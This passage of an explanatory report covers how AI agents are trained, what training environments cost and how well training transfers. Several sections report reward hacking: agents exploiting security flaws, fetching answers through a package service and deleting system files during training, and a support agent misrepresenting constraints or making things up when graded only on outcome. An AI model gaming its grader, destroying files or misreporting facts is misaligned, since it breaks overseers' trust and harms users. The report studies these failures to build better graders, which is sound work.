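# What AI agents can realistically be trained on, and how far training covers the conditions of their use

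## What is an AI agent trained on, and what counts as covering its conditions of use?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. It is usually built around a large language model. A program called the scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. The model writes a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits its work or runs out of time.

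Developers train agents on material they can collect in bulk and score quickly: existing text, recordings of successful work, and practice tasks that a computer can mark. Users then give the agents larger, messier work whose results may take months to appear. How well the training prepares an agent for that work depends on what the two have in common. Agents that fix software bugs are a good first example because researchers have published their training in unusual detail.

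### From text to a working agent

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe one such agent stage by stage in *SWE-Master*. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a publicly available model for writing code, and measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 Python projects.

The first stage, pretraining, was already complete when they began. In pretraining, a model reads a very large amount of text and code and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. The model learns Python this way, along with the conventions of software projects and much of what programmers have written about their own mistakes. It gets almost no practice solving problems on a live computer.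 The starting model resolved 6.2% of the benchmark's issues.

Next came fine-tuning on demonstrations. Two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each practice issue between 3 and 12 times. Song and colleagues threw out the failed attempts and the very long ones, along with every issue that the two teachers always solved or never solved. That left 12,567 recordings, and the model went through the set five times, learning to reproduce the teachers' reasoning and commands. Its score rose to 57.8%. (The 6.2% comes from a different scaffold, so training may not account for the whole jump.)

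In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts instead of copying a teacher. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. This raised the agent's performance from 57.8% to 61.4%.

Imitation produced most of the measurable gain here, because there were better models to imitate. A laboratory at the frontier has fewer such models. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build practice tasks. One founder told them that trailing laboratories lean towards demonstrations because large-scale RL is hard to run. Among the people they interviewed, though, RL was still the main use for practice tasks.

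### One practice task

The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on (files, programs, websites, simulated people), together with the rules for how it responds. For the bug-fixing agent, it is a code repository at a given commit (one saved version of the project), on an isolated virtual computer with a terminal. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as having a state, which each action changes with some probability and which the agent observes only partially. In a repository of a thousand files, for example, the agent knows the contents of only the files it has opened.

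The *task* is the objective and a way of marking it. Here the agent gets a written description of the bug, and the project's test suite includes tests that fail because of it. The *grader* is the test, program, model or person that scores the attempt. Song and colleagues' grader runs the tests that failed before and should now pass, and the tests that passed before and should still pass. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The grader therefore detects some side effects, but only those covered by existing tests.

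An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from its start to its scoring. Song and colleagues cap each episode at 150 turns and 5,400 seconds (90 minutes). An action's *horizon* is the time between the action and the last result used to judge it. In their setup, that result comes from the test run at the end of the episode, so no action has a horizon much longer than 90 minutes.

Small rules in this set-up have large effects on behaviour. Early in RL, about 20% of the agent's episodes ran out of time or turns before it submitted anything, and so scored 0. Song and colleagues found that in roughly 24% of these episodes, the unsubmitted code resolved the issue, but the agent had kept writing and rerunning its own tests instead of submitting the fix. They changed the rule so that the grader marks whatever code exists at the cut-off, for half credit, and training became stable.

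A grader that runs tests needs a working software environment, which most available tasks lack. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) pools over 180,000 software tasks from public collections, and 13,500 of them came with a working environment. When developers can't run the tests, they use other graders, often a second language model that judges the proposed repair by reading it.

### What one update does

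In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a bug-fixing agent on 16 issues at a time with 64 attempts at each, so each update of the weights uses 1,024 episodes. Suppose that 4 of the 64 attempts at one issue pass.

They use a method named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same issue. The comparison yields a number for each attempt, its advantage, which *DAPO* (2025) gives in the standard form:

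$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{64})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{64})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$. Four attempts score 1 and sixty score 0, so the mean is 4/64 = 0.0625. When every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that pass. In this case it is $\sqrt{0.0625 \times 0.9375} \approx 0.242$. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.9, and each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about −0.26.

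The update raises the probability of the tokens that the model wrote in the four passing attempts, with a weight of 3.9, and lowers the probability of those in the sixty failures, with a weight of 0.26. The weights total about 15.5 on each side. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so if the agent read six irrelevant files before it found the bug, the update gives those steps the same weight as the fix. This effect cancels out only if such detours are just as common among the failures.

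The advantages change a good deal with the number of passes:

| Passes out of 64 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.124 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 63 | 0.984 | 0.124 | +0.13 | −7.94 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

In the top and bottom rows, every score equals the mean, so the numerator and the advantage are zero for all 64 attempts. (The denominator is also zero, but Li and colleagues' version of the formula adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The developer has paid for 64 episodes that give no direction for updating the weights, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves.

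This is why developers want so many attempts. If an agent solves an issue one time in sixteen, all the attempts in a group of four will fail 77% of the time, making the group useless. In a group of 64, they will all fail less than 2% of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

This is also why developers filter tasks. Yang and colleagues first ran 16 trial attempts at every issue, then removed the issues the model always solved and 90% of those it never solved. *NGRPO* (2025) argues against throwing out the groups in which every attempt fails, because failures carry information too, and proposes a way to use them. The model may also become able to solve an issue later in training that it can't solve now. Still, at any given moment, GRPO in its usual form trains an agent only on tasks that the current model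 sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and that have a grader that returns a result within minutes.

### The same agent in a company

Suppose the agent now works at a firm that sells accounting software. A manager writes that the export page "feels slow again". No test is failing, and it isn't clear whether the problem is the page, the database or the manager's laptop. While the agent works, two colleagues change the same files. The agent speeds up the page by copying some tax logic into it, and all the tests pass. A year later the tax rules change, and a programmer updates one copy but misses the other. Some customers send out wrong invoices, and nobody traces the fault back to the agent.

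*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. *Coverage* is the extent to which training included situations like those in use. The word "like" has to carry some weight in that definition. No practice task came from this firm's repository, and that alone need not matter, any more than it matters that a new employee has never seen it. It matters more that every practice issue came with tests and a known fix, while the manager's request came with neither. (A later section turns coverage into a formula.)

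Some of the shift comes from practical limits on training environments. Li and colleagues write that developers rarely train agents in real environments because it costs too much, mistakes can do damage, the data are private, and nobody can reset the world to run the same episode again. Simulations built by hand avoid those problems, but they contain only the scenarios that someone thought to build. Other parts of the shift are deliberate. Song and colleagues block the two commands that display a project's history, because the agent could look up the official fix there instead of working it out. The precaution is sensible, but it gives the agent no practice with a tool that programmers in a company use all the time.

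The year-old tax bug is a different sort of problem, and describing it requires separating two uses of measurement. *Training feedback* consists of scores cheap and fast enough to use for changing the model's weights. Yang and colleagues need 1,024 of them for each update. *Deployment evaluation* is the slower, costlier evidence people use to decide whether to release a system, keep it in use or withdraw it, such as a senior engineer's review of six months of the agent's work or a tally of customer complaints. The AI researcher Richard Ngo drew this distinction in 2021, in an exchange with Paul Christiano. A firm can wait half a year for one verdict on one system, but not for each of the thousand scores in an update.

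So training can fail to cover the conditions of use in two ways. First, the agent may meet a situation that training never contained, such as colleagues editing a file while it is working on it. A developer who knows about this gap can try to close it by adding simulated colleagues to the training environments, and may still be able to use the old grader, which checks whether the tests pass at the end. Second, the agent may do something that has a result training never measured. Copying a function is common in programming, and the practice episodes must contain many examples of it, but they end before anyone has to maintain the duplicated code over the following year. The grader gives the copied logic a score of 1, and if the attempt was one of four passes in 64, the update pushes the model towards copying with a weight of 3.9. More episodes with the same grader would strengthen the habit.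 One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that many solutions pass the tests, and that some of them involve better design decisions, which the tests do not measure.

Two benchmarks from 2026 are meant to measure this kind of delayed harm, and their results differ somewhat on where it appears. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code as the requirements change, whereas most benchmarks judge an agent once, against a complete specification. In its illustrative task, the share of correct behaviour falls from 1.00 to 0.10 as the work goes on, while the code becomes more repetitive and its complexity becomes concentrated in a few functions. This is a single task, picked to make the point, but it fits well with the account above, in which bad structure comes first and wrong results follow.

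*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) follows agents through three successive changes to a project, with each agent building on the previous one's code. At most 24% of these episodes stay fully resolved through all three changes. An agent that solved each change 62% of the time would get about the same result, so the figure is less bad than it sounds. The paper's comparison of agents' code with the developers' own as a starting point for the next change is more informative. When the earlier tests still passed, the agents' code was as good a starting point as the developers', and none of the structural properties examined could predict problems. The harm came from earlier tests that an agent had caused to fail and left failing.

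If that holds up, some of the harm that seems long-term is easy to measure, because a grader can rerun the old tests after each new change and feed the result back into training. Rerunning them would still not catch the duplicated tax logic, because no test compared the two copies. Three changes are also a short history for a product that a company may maintain for a decade. According to the study, longer chains would be needed to find out how long a test stays broken and whether later agents repair it.

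## What data and training environments can developers get?

Developers train agents on six main sources: public text, expert demonstrations, people's ratings of answers, problems with checkable answers, purpose-built environments, and records of real work. Only environments respond to an agent's actions, but usable ones are far scarcer than text, which developers can collect in trillions of tokens.

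### Text and demonstrations

Public text is by far the largest source. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes pretraining a model on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-AI, another Chinese developer, used 45 trillion tokens of text and images for the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and nobody has to write the material specially for it. But people mostly publish finished work, which is a problem for training agents. A program on the web seldom comes with a record of the commands its author tried first or the time they spent on the wrong file.

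Developers now use models to write some of the missing text. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence generated about 10 trillion tokens for pretraining, and four of its models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The team published its training data and the programs it used to make the data along with *K2-Horizon* (2026). One of the released datasets covers reasoning, planning and games. It is 8.37 terabytes, which is larger than the team's web text dataset.

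A demonstration is a step-by-step record of a completed task. Experts make or check some demonstrations, but models now produce a large share, as they did for the bug-fixing agent. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi collected millions of examples with responses from its own specialised models (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). In their interview study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain heard that demonstrations are practical when a good attempt is easy to produce but a reliable grader is not.

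Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, an account of a research agent, says the developers avoided relying on demonstrations because long tasks in changing environments are hard to label, and a recording made with one version of a tool is a poor guide once the tool changes. A model that learns from another model is also limited by what its teacher can do, because a teacher that can't solve a task leaves no successful recording of it. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a researcher's overview of the field, adds that many commercial models hide their reasoning, so a student can copy only their actions. In R2E-Gym, one of the systems in the overview, the agent scored 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified with the reasoning and 30.4% without it.

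Every recording also follows a single path through its task. If the agent makes a mistake that the demonstrator never made, it has no example of how to recover.

### Ratings and checkable answers

To train a model on human ratings, developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer in each pair, and train a second model to predict those preferences. They then use its predictions as the score in RL. Developers used this method before they trained on mathematics and code at scale, and it suits qualities such as tone and helpfulness. People can judge a short answer in a minute or two, but they would have to redo much of an agent's work to find the errors in a task that took it several hours, and raters who don't do this are judging how the result looks.

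Developers use models for much of this judging. For helpfulness and safety, Xiaomi has a strong language model score each answer against a reference answer and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. This is cheap, but it is easier to exploit than a test that runs the agent's work, because the model in training can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

Problems with checkable answers mostly don't need a judge. A mathematics problem usually doesn't need an environment either. It needs only a correct answer that a program can compare with the model's, so these tasks are cheap and plentiful. But other kinds of tasks may be displacing them. A founder told Barber and Denain that practice in mathematics carries over less well to other skills.

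DeepSeek-AI applied the same idea to web search in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). One agent researches an obscure subject and writes a question with a known answer. Several other agents try to answer it, and another agent checks all the answers. DeepSeek-AI keeps the question only if the reference answer is right and every attempt is wrong. This produces difficult questions with little human work, but people who ask for research rarely want a single obscure fact. DeepSeek-AI therefore added examples from its general helpfulness data, scored against rubrics, to bring the training closer to ordinary use.

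### Building an environment

Software is the easiest field to build training environments for, because public repositories already contain bug reports, accepted fixes and tests. DeepSeek-AI started from millions of reports paired with fixes. An agent installed the software for each project, and the company kept an environment only if the accepted fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no other tests. This left tens of thousands of environments. Xiaomi's automatic set-up succeeded 70% of the time across eight programming languages.

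Developers can also create repair tasks by breaking a working system. Li and colleagues describe CLI-Gym, a project in which agents deliberately damage a command-line environment to produce faults for other agents to repair. Developers can then grade the repair with a check that the system passed before it was damaged.

Office work has no equivalent of GitHub, the site where most of these repositories are public. Suppliers instead build copies of products such as Slack or SAP. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many of these copies are buggy websites, quickly generated with a model and useless for training.

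Developers can instead generate the whole environment. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an agent fills a database with information from the web and writes a set of tools for querying it. The agent then writes an easy task, a program that solves it, and a program that checks the solution. It makes the task harder in stages and updates both programs.

In one of these tasks, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant appears twice. The limits on restaurant and ticket prices depend on what the second night's hotel costs. Finding an itinerary that meets these requirements takes a long search, but checking one is simple. The checker can't measure whether the traveller would enjoy the trip, and the task doesn't prepare an agent to deal with a hotel that has lost the booking.

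### What tasks and environments cost

Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, so each price below is based on a few people's experience or one outside estimate. The figures date from around the start of 2026, and Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year.

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000, for complex software tasks |
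| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
| One contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Compute for training on one task | About $2,400 |

An expensive copy can still be good value, because one copy of an application may support hundreds of tasks. The $300,000 copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if it is used for 300 of them. A coding environment more often holds a single task, but it costs relatively little to set up.

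The compute figure comes from Mechanize, a company that builds environments. Its estimate assumes five rounds of 64 attempts at a task, at about $7.50 per attempt. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a much lower range in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guesses that training on a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. The two estimates differ mainly in the cost of an attempt. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the higher figure, because it supports the argument that cheap tasks end up costing more. If Mechanize is right, a faulty task bought for $200 wastes about $2,400 of compute, compared with $10 at the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

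### Why good tasks are hard to make in bulk

A task has to suit the model's current ability, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of those at 0% become learnable as training goes on. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, a developer might drop the task and move on to harder ones.

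A pass rate of 0% may mean a task is hard or impossible. A supplier can find out which by having a second person solve it without seeing the answer, but that takes more of an expert's time. DeepSeek-AI kept only the invented tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes the impossible ones, but a task with a true pass rate of 1% would also fail the filter 37% of the time. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that in a system called Endless Terminals, a similar filter with 16 attempts removed about half of the tasks left after the building stage.

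The grader also has to resist *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's author wanted, for example by looking up the official fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this resistance as the most important quality of a task, and one founder said that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Task authors can close only the loopholes they have noticed, while the agent makes thousands of attempts during training, which reinforces whichever ones score well.

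DeepSeek-AI often saw this while training *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and some obtained answers through a service that supplies software packages. Others deleted important system files or the whole file system.

DeepSeek-AI uses agents for most of its quality control. One agent designs a coding task and the points to check, and another builds it and removes traces of the solution. Several other agents attempt the task. An inspection agent then looks through their attempts for errors and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes the problems before the task is checked again. The company also re-examines tasks when it uses them in a new training run, since each run produces new attempts.

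Suppliers who rely on people also struggle to maintain quality. The founders and researchers in Barber and Denain's study said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to supervise. Suppliers have to make sure that contractors verify their tasks and don't hand the job to a chatbot. The best task writers also understand what current models can and can't do, so fewer experts are suitable. One founder said that the only thing limiting the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

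### Records of real work

DeepSeek-AI took the task descriptions for *DeepSeek-V3.2* from the internet or generated them, and none came from real users' sessions. By September 2026 it had begun to use real sessions. Employees and outside partners use its latest model in their jobs and can choose to send back their sessions. For office work, DeepSeek-AI builds tools that copy the inputs, outputs and rules of the software in those sessions, then recreates situations in which the model failed. For code, it keeps the most complex sessions and those in which the model did badly. The developers of *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model for command-line work, also draw on workspace files and what they call industrial data.

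One advantage of records over invented tasks is that somebody needed the work done. However, a record shows only what followed from the action a person took, and an agent in training will try others. If an employee gave a customer a refund, the record does not show how the customer would have responded to a refusal, so the developer has to simulate that response.

Some suppliers sell environments built from the records of whole companies. Scale AI's *RL Environments* advertises one made from the 2023 to 2026 history of a mobile game studio with 51 employees. Scale AI says it anonymised the records and then filled them in again to keep them coherent, and that the longest tasks take more than 500 tool calls. The full product covers four companies, with over 2,000 tasks and 870,000 documents and other artifacts.

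These claims about realism come from the seller. The page also advertises gains of 13 percentage points on one tool-use benchmark and 3 on another from training a 27-billion-parameter model. But it lists those gains under the other three companies, which Scale AI reconstructed, so they are not evidence that the game studio's real history makes better training material. Even complete company records would leave out whatever the staff settled over the phone.

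### Which work gets covered first

Training environments first covered mathematics and code, and are now growing fastest in office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer databases. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Mathematics is the easiest to score. Code is nearly as easy and has a huge market. Office software is valuable too, and much of the work in it changes a database, so a program can compare the final entries with the expected ones.

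Many of the gaps also exist because some work is hard to score. No program can decide whether a plan or an explanation is good, so developers use rubrics and model judges instead. But developers are finding ways to score more kinds of work. Xiaomi, for example, grades web pages by giving a model a video of the page in use and having it score both appearance and behaviour.

Large changes to software are scarce for a different reason. R2E-Gym includes only bug fixes that touch at most five non-test files and at most 100 lines, because the environment has to be reproducible. An agent trained on fixes of that size gets little practice at reorganising a product.

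Work that involves other people is hard to cover because someone has to play them. Developers usually have a language model play the customer. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, some developers exclude episodes from training when the simulated customer misbehaves. The simulation gets harder when the customer can also take actions, such as restarting the phone the agent is trying to fix.

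Other gaps depend on whether the software's owner cooperates with AI developers. Benchling has worked with Anthropic on biology workflows, and Shopify and Stripe have worked with OpenAI on shopping, but Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. A developer can build a copy of an online shop without the owner's help, but has to guess how the systems behind its pages work.

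Projects that last for months are missing because their results arrive too late to use as training feedback.

### How many tasks developers have disclosed

Two developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have published counts by type of task in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026).

| Type of task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
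|---|---|---|
| Software and command line | 24,667 | 120,000 |
| Web search | 50,275 | 150,000 |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 50,000 |
| Problems solved by running code | 5,908 | (none listed) |
| Total | 85,267 | 320,000 |

Search and code make up most of DeepSeek-AI's and Xiaomi's collections. General tool use, the category closest to office work, accounts for 5% of DeepSeek-AI's tasks and 16% of Xiaomi's. It is the only category in which both companies invented the environments as well as the requests. DeepSeek-AI's 4,417 general tasks share 1,827 environments.

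Figures from later in 2026 are much larger, but they count sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which agents work. DeepSeek-AI writes that training *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* raised demand to millions of sandboxes running at once. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a summary of Moonshot AI's report on a later model, gives a figure of 51 million sandboxes for RL. If each sandbox held one attempt, and each task got 64 attempts in each of five rounds, the total would correspond to about 160,000 tasks. The real number could be far from that, since it depends on how often Moonshot AI reused its tasks.

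Closed laboratories publish little about their training tasks, so a count from OpenAI or Anthropic might look quite different from the table above. Most of what outsiders know about their spending comes from suppliers, interviews and the press. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year.

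### Are environments the bottleneck?

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* that a lack of suitable training environments might delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a very wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. He compared two hypotheses. The "easy paths" hypothesis is that many environments would lead a sufficiently large model to general intelligence. The "hard paths" hypothesis is that few would, and that most would leave the model with narrow skills useful only where it learned them.

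Ngo thought the second hypothesis deserved more attention. Researchers had repeatedly expected a task to require general intelligence, then built a narrow system that could do it, as with chess, Go and StarCraft. A training score measures performance on the training task, so it can't directly reward skill at very different tasks, and nobody can train a model on all of them.

Ngo argued that human evolution doesn't show that a suitable environment is easy to find, because a species can only consider the question if its own environment produced intelligence, however unusual that environment was.

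One commenter objected that progress on Go had never been held up by the lack of a good simulator, and that the developers of GPT-3, then the leading language model, hadn't needed to use all their text even once. Ngo responded by asking whether researchers who suddenly had 10,000 times as much compute, and algorithms ten years ahead of their time, would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI. If not, environments would become a bottleneck unless someone worked on them in the meantime. He conceded that this claim was much weaker as a description of 2020, and that GPT-3 had moved him towards thinking that the environment matters less.

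By 2025, some people were arguing that AI companies had spent heavily on RL compute but had used it on poor environments. They expected capability to jump well above its existing trend in the next year or two, once the companies got good environments.

Greenblatt disagreed because he thought companies had been acquiring better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and that this already accounted for a substantial part of the progress people were extrapolating. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each feel like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and it would slow down without new ones. He expected better environments to matter a lot without causing a jump in progress. He thought a sudden breakthrough was possible but saw little public evidence that one was coming.

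The interviews support the claim that good environments are in short supply, and money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, more than Xiaomi's entire collection. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. The harder problem is finding enough people, or good enough models, to check the tasks.

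In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek-AI attributes essentially all of the model's gains after pretraining to better data and environments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company kept its training algorithms the same, so the gains could hardly have come from them. It also changed the amount of training along with the tasks and environments, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better tasks from that of more compute.

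Most of the published training results look gradual. DeepSeek-AI's benchmark scores rose as RL continued, and Xiaomi's coding scores rose over training on about 120,000 environments. According to the overview, adding environments in two other projects helped a lot at first and then progressively less. This is closer to what Greenblatt expected than to a sudden jump, although we can't tell from one training run's curve whether the whole field is above its trend.

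Benchmark scores have risen quickly. In DeepSeek-AI's December 2025 comparison, the best model scored 38.6% on Tool-Decathlon, a test of work across many software tools. The largest *K2-Horizon* model scores 65.3% on a later version of the test. Some of that gap may come from changes to the test. A benchmark can also go from hard to fairly easy within a year even when overall progress is steady.

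Greenblatt guessed that models might be about three years away from building high-quality environments mostly on their own. That guess now looks too slow, because a year later DeepSeek-AI's agents were choosing starting points in real projects, then building, testing and repairing the tasks. The company still describes this ability as far from perfect, and its staff and partners supply many of the sessions that the agents start from. Even so, if inspection agents become reliable enough to replace most human checking, the limit on quality that Barber and Denain's interviewees described could ease quickly.

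Ngo's original question is still open. Developers in 2026 clearly know what to spend more compute on, which is some evidence against his worry. But their main approach has been to add environments for each kind of work they want an agent to do, which is also what one would expect if the hard paths hypothesis were true.

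## How well does training in built or simulated environments carry over to new ones?

Developers can't build an environment for every office an agent might work in, so they rely heavily on *transfer*, which is improvement on tasks or environments the agent did not train on. The published experiments give mixed results. After training in one simulated company, a large model got better at several other tests of tool use. A much smaller model trained in a single text game or shopping site usually got worse in the other environments.

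### Four ways practice differs from work

Engineers who train robots in simulators call the drop in performance in the physical world the *sim-to-real gap*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the same idea to agents built on language models. They write the gap as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), and $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are its scores on the same measure in simulation and in the real setting. If an agent handles 80% of expense claims correctly in the simulator and 55% at a real company, the gap is 25 percentage points. Liu, Chen and colleagues trace the gap to differences between the two settings in what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the world changes, and what earns a reward.

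In training, every request to move a meeting might include the calendar's identifier, while someone in an office is more likely to write "can you move my thing with Priya?" A company called Turing measured the effect of this difference in Calendar Gym, an environment for scheduling tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the tasks named explicit identifiers, and about 40% when the same tasks used ordinary descriptions. Turing didn't train an agent on one wording and test it on the other, but the result gives an idea of how much difficulty a developer can accidentally remove by tidying up the requests.

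The user's language can have a similar effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the requests were in Chinese instead of English, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Often the models interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English.

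The tools available to an agent may differ between training and use. A training environment may have one tool for creating an invoice, while a real company may have three with nearly the same name, one of which writes to a closed ledger. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest testing for this problem with decoy tools that have the right name but empty or incorrect descriptions.

A *transition* is how the world changes after an action. In a simple simulator, a request to book a meeting room succeeds at once. In a real office, the booking service may time out after reserving the room, so the agent tries again and books a second one.

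A grader may give full marks for a refund of the right amount, even though the company also cares about what the agent told the customer. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a customer-support simulator at Uber. When the grader rewarded only the outcome, the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive score. It also made things up in about 3.8% of episodes. The paper doesn't give the number of episodes behind these figures. The researchers then added checks to the grader, which now compares the agent's factual claims with what the tools returned and counts the records at the end to catch any that the agent shouldn't have created.

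These categories help identify a problem, but Liu, Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much each contributes to the overall gap. An experiment that moves an agent to a new environment usually changes all four at once.

### Training in an imitation company

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes Corecraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts where the agent works in customer support. The simulation has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and warranties. It also reproduces some problems of real company data, such as conflicting timestamps and searches that cut off results without warning. When GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for one product, its search returned exactly ten results, the earliest from 18 November, and it reported them as the complete list.

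Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and a language model judged each final answer against criteria written by experts. In training, the score was the share of criteria the answer met. In testing, an answer had to meet all of them to pass.

After one pass through the training tasks, the model's pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Mehta and colleagues chose the held-out tasks at random from the same simulated shop, with the same tools and records, so this result mostly concerns new tasks in a familiar place. The gains on outside benchmarks are better evidence of transfer:

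| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel (making several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service for another shop) | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Tool-Decathlon (long tasks across 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |

Practice in one shop unsurprisingly helps with another. Tool-Decathlon is a harder test of transfer because it includes work such as grading students' assignments and managing servers. The trained model also became more reliable there, solving 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, compared with 10 before training.

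However, Mehta and colleagues did not run a control, such as giving the same model the same amount of RL in a plainer environment. They leave comparisons with synthetic tasks, simpler criteria and less complex records to future work. The gains on outside benchmarks could therefore come from Corecraft's realism or from practice at calling tools of any kind. The trained model also took more turns on each Tool-Decathlon task (33.2 on average, up from 27.9), so it may have improved partly by giving up less easily.

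All six authors work for Surge AI, which built Corecraft as the first in a suite of training environments. They don't say whether the suite is for sale, but the company has an interest in showing that carefully made environments produce better agents.

### The generalization tax

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got much less encouraging results in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They used the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four text environments. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a description. In Sokoban, it pushes a box around a grid without getting it stuck. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in SciWorld, it does somewhat similar but harder tasks in a laboratory.

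The model was trained in one environment at a time and tested in the other three. It had first been fine-tuned on recordings from every environment except Sokoban, because the original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld and its success rate there could hardly have fallen. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the later part of training and three repeats.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
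|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before RL) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Scores in the trained environment (in bold) rose by 20 to 61 points. All twelve of the other scores fell, by about 2 to 8 points. (Elsewhere in the paper, the WebShop score after ALFWorld training is 17.8 instead of 30.5, which would make that loss much larger.)

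Some losses were worse without the fine-tuning. When the model that hadn't been fine-tuned was trained in Sokoban, its WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. It had started near zero on WebShop and learned the task in just 20 steps of RL, so the Sokoban training was overwriting a newly learned skill. Its Sokoban score, however, rose slightly after training in other environments.

Liu, Guan and colleagues found several ways to reduce the tax:

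- **Irrelevant text.** In half of the training episodes, they added details that had nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of a wall. Compared with ordinary RL, this raised 11 of the 15 scores in untrained environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. After WebShop training, for example, the ALFWorld score was 25.8% instead of 17.0%. Most of the scores still ended up below where they had been before RL.
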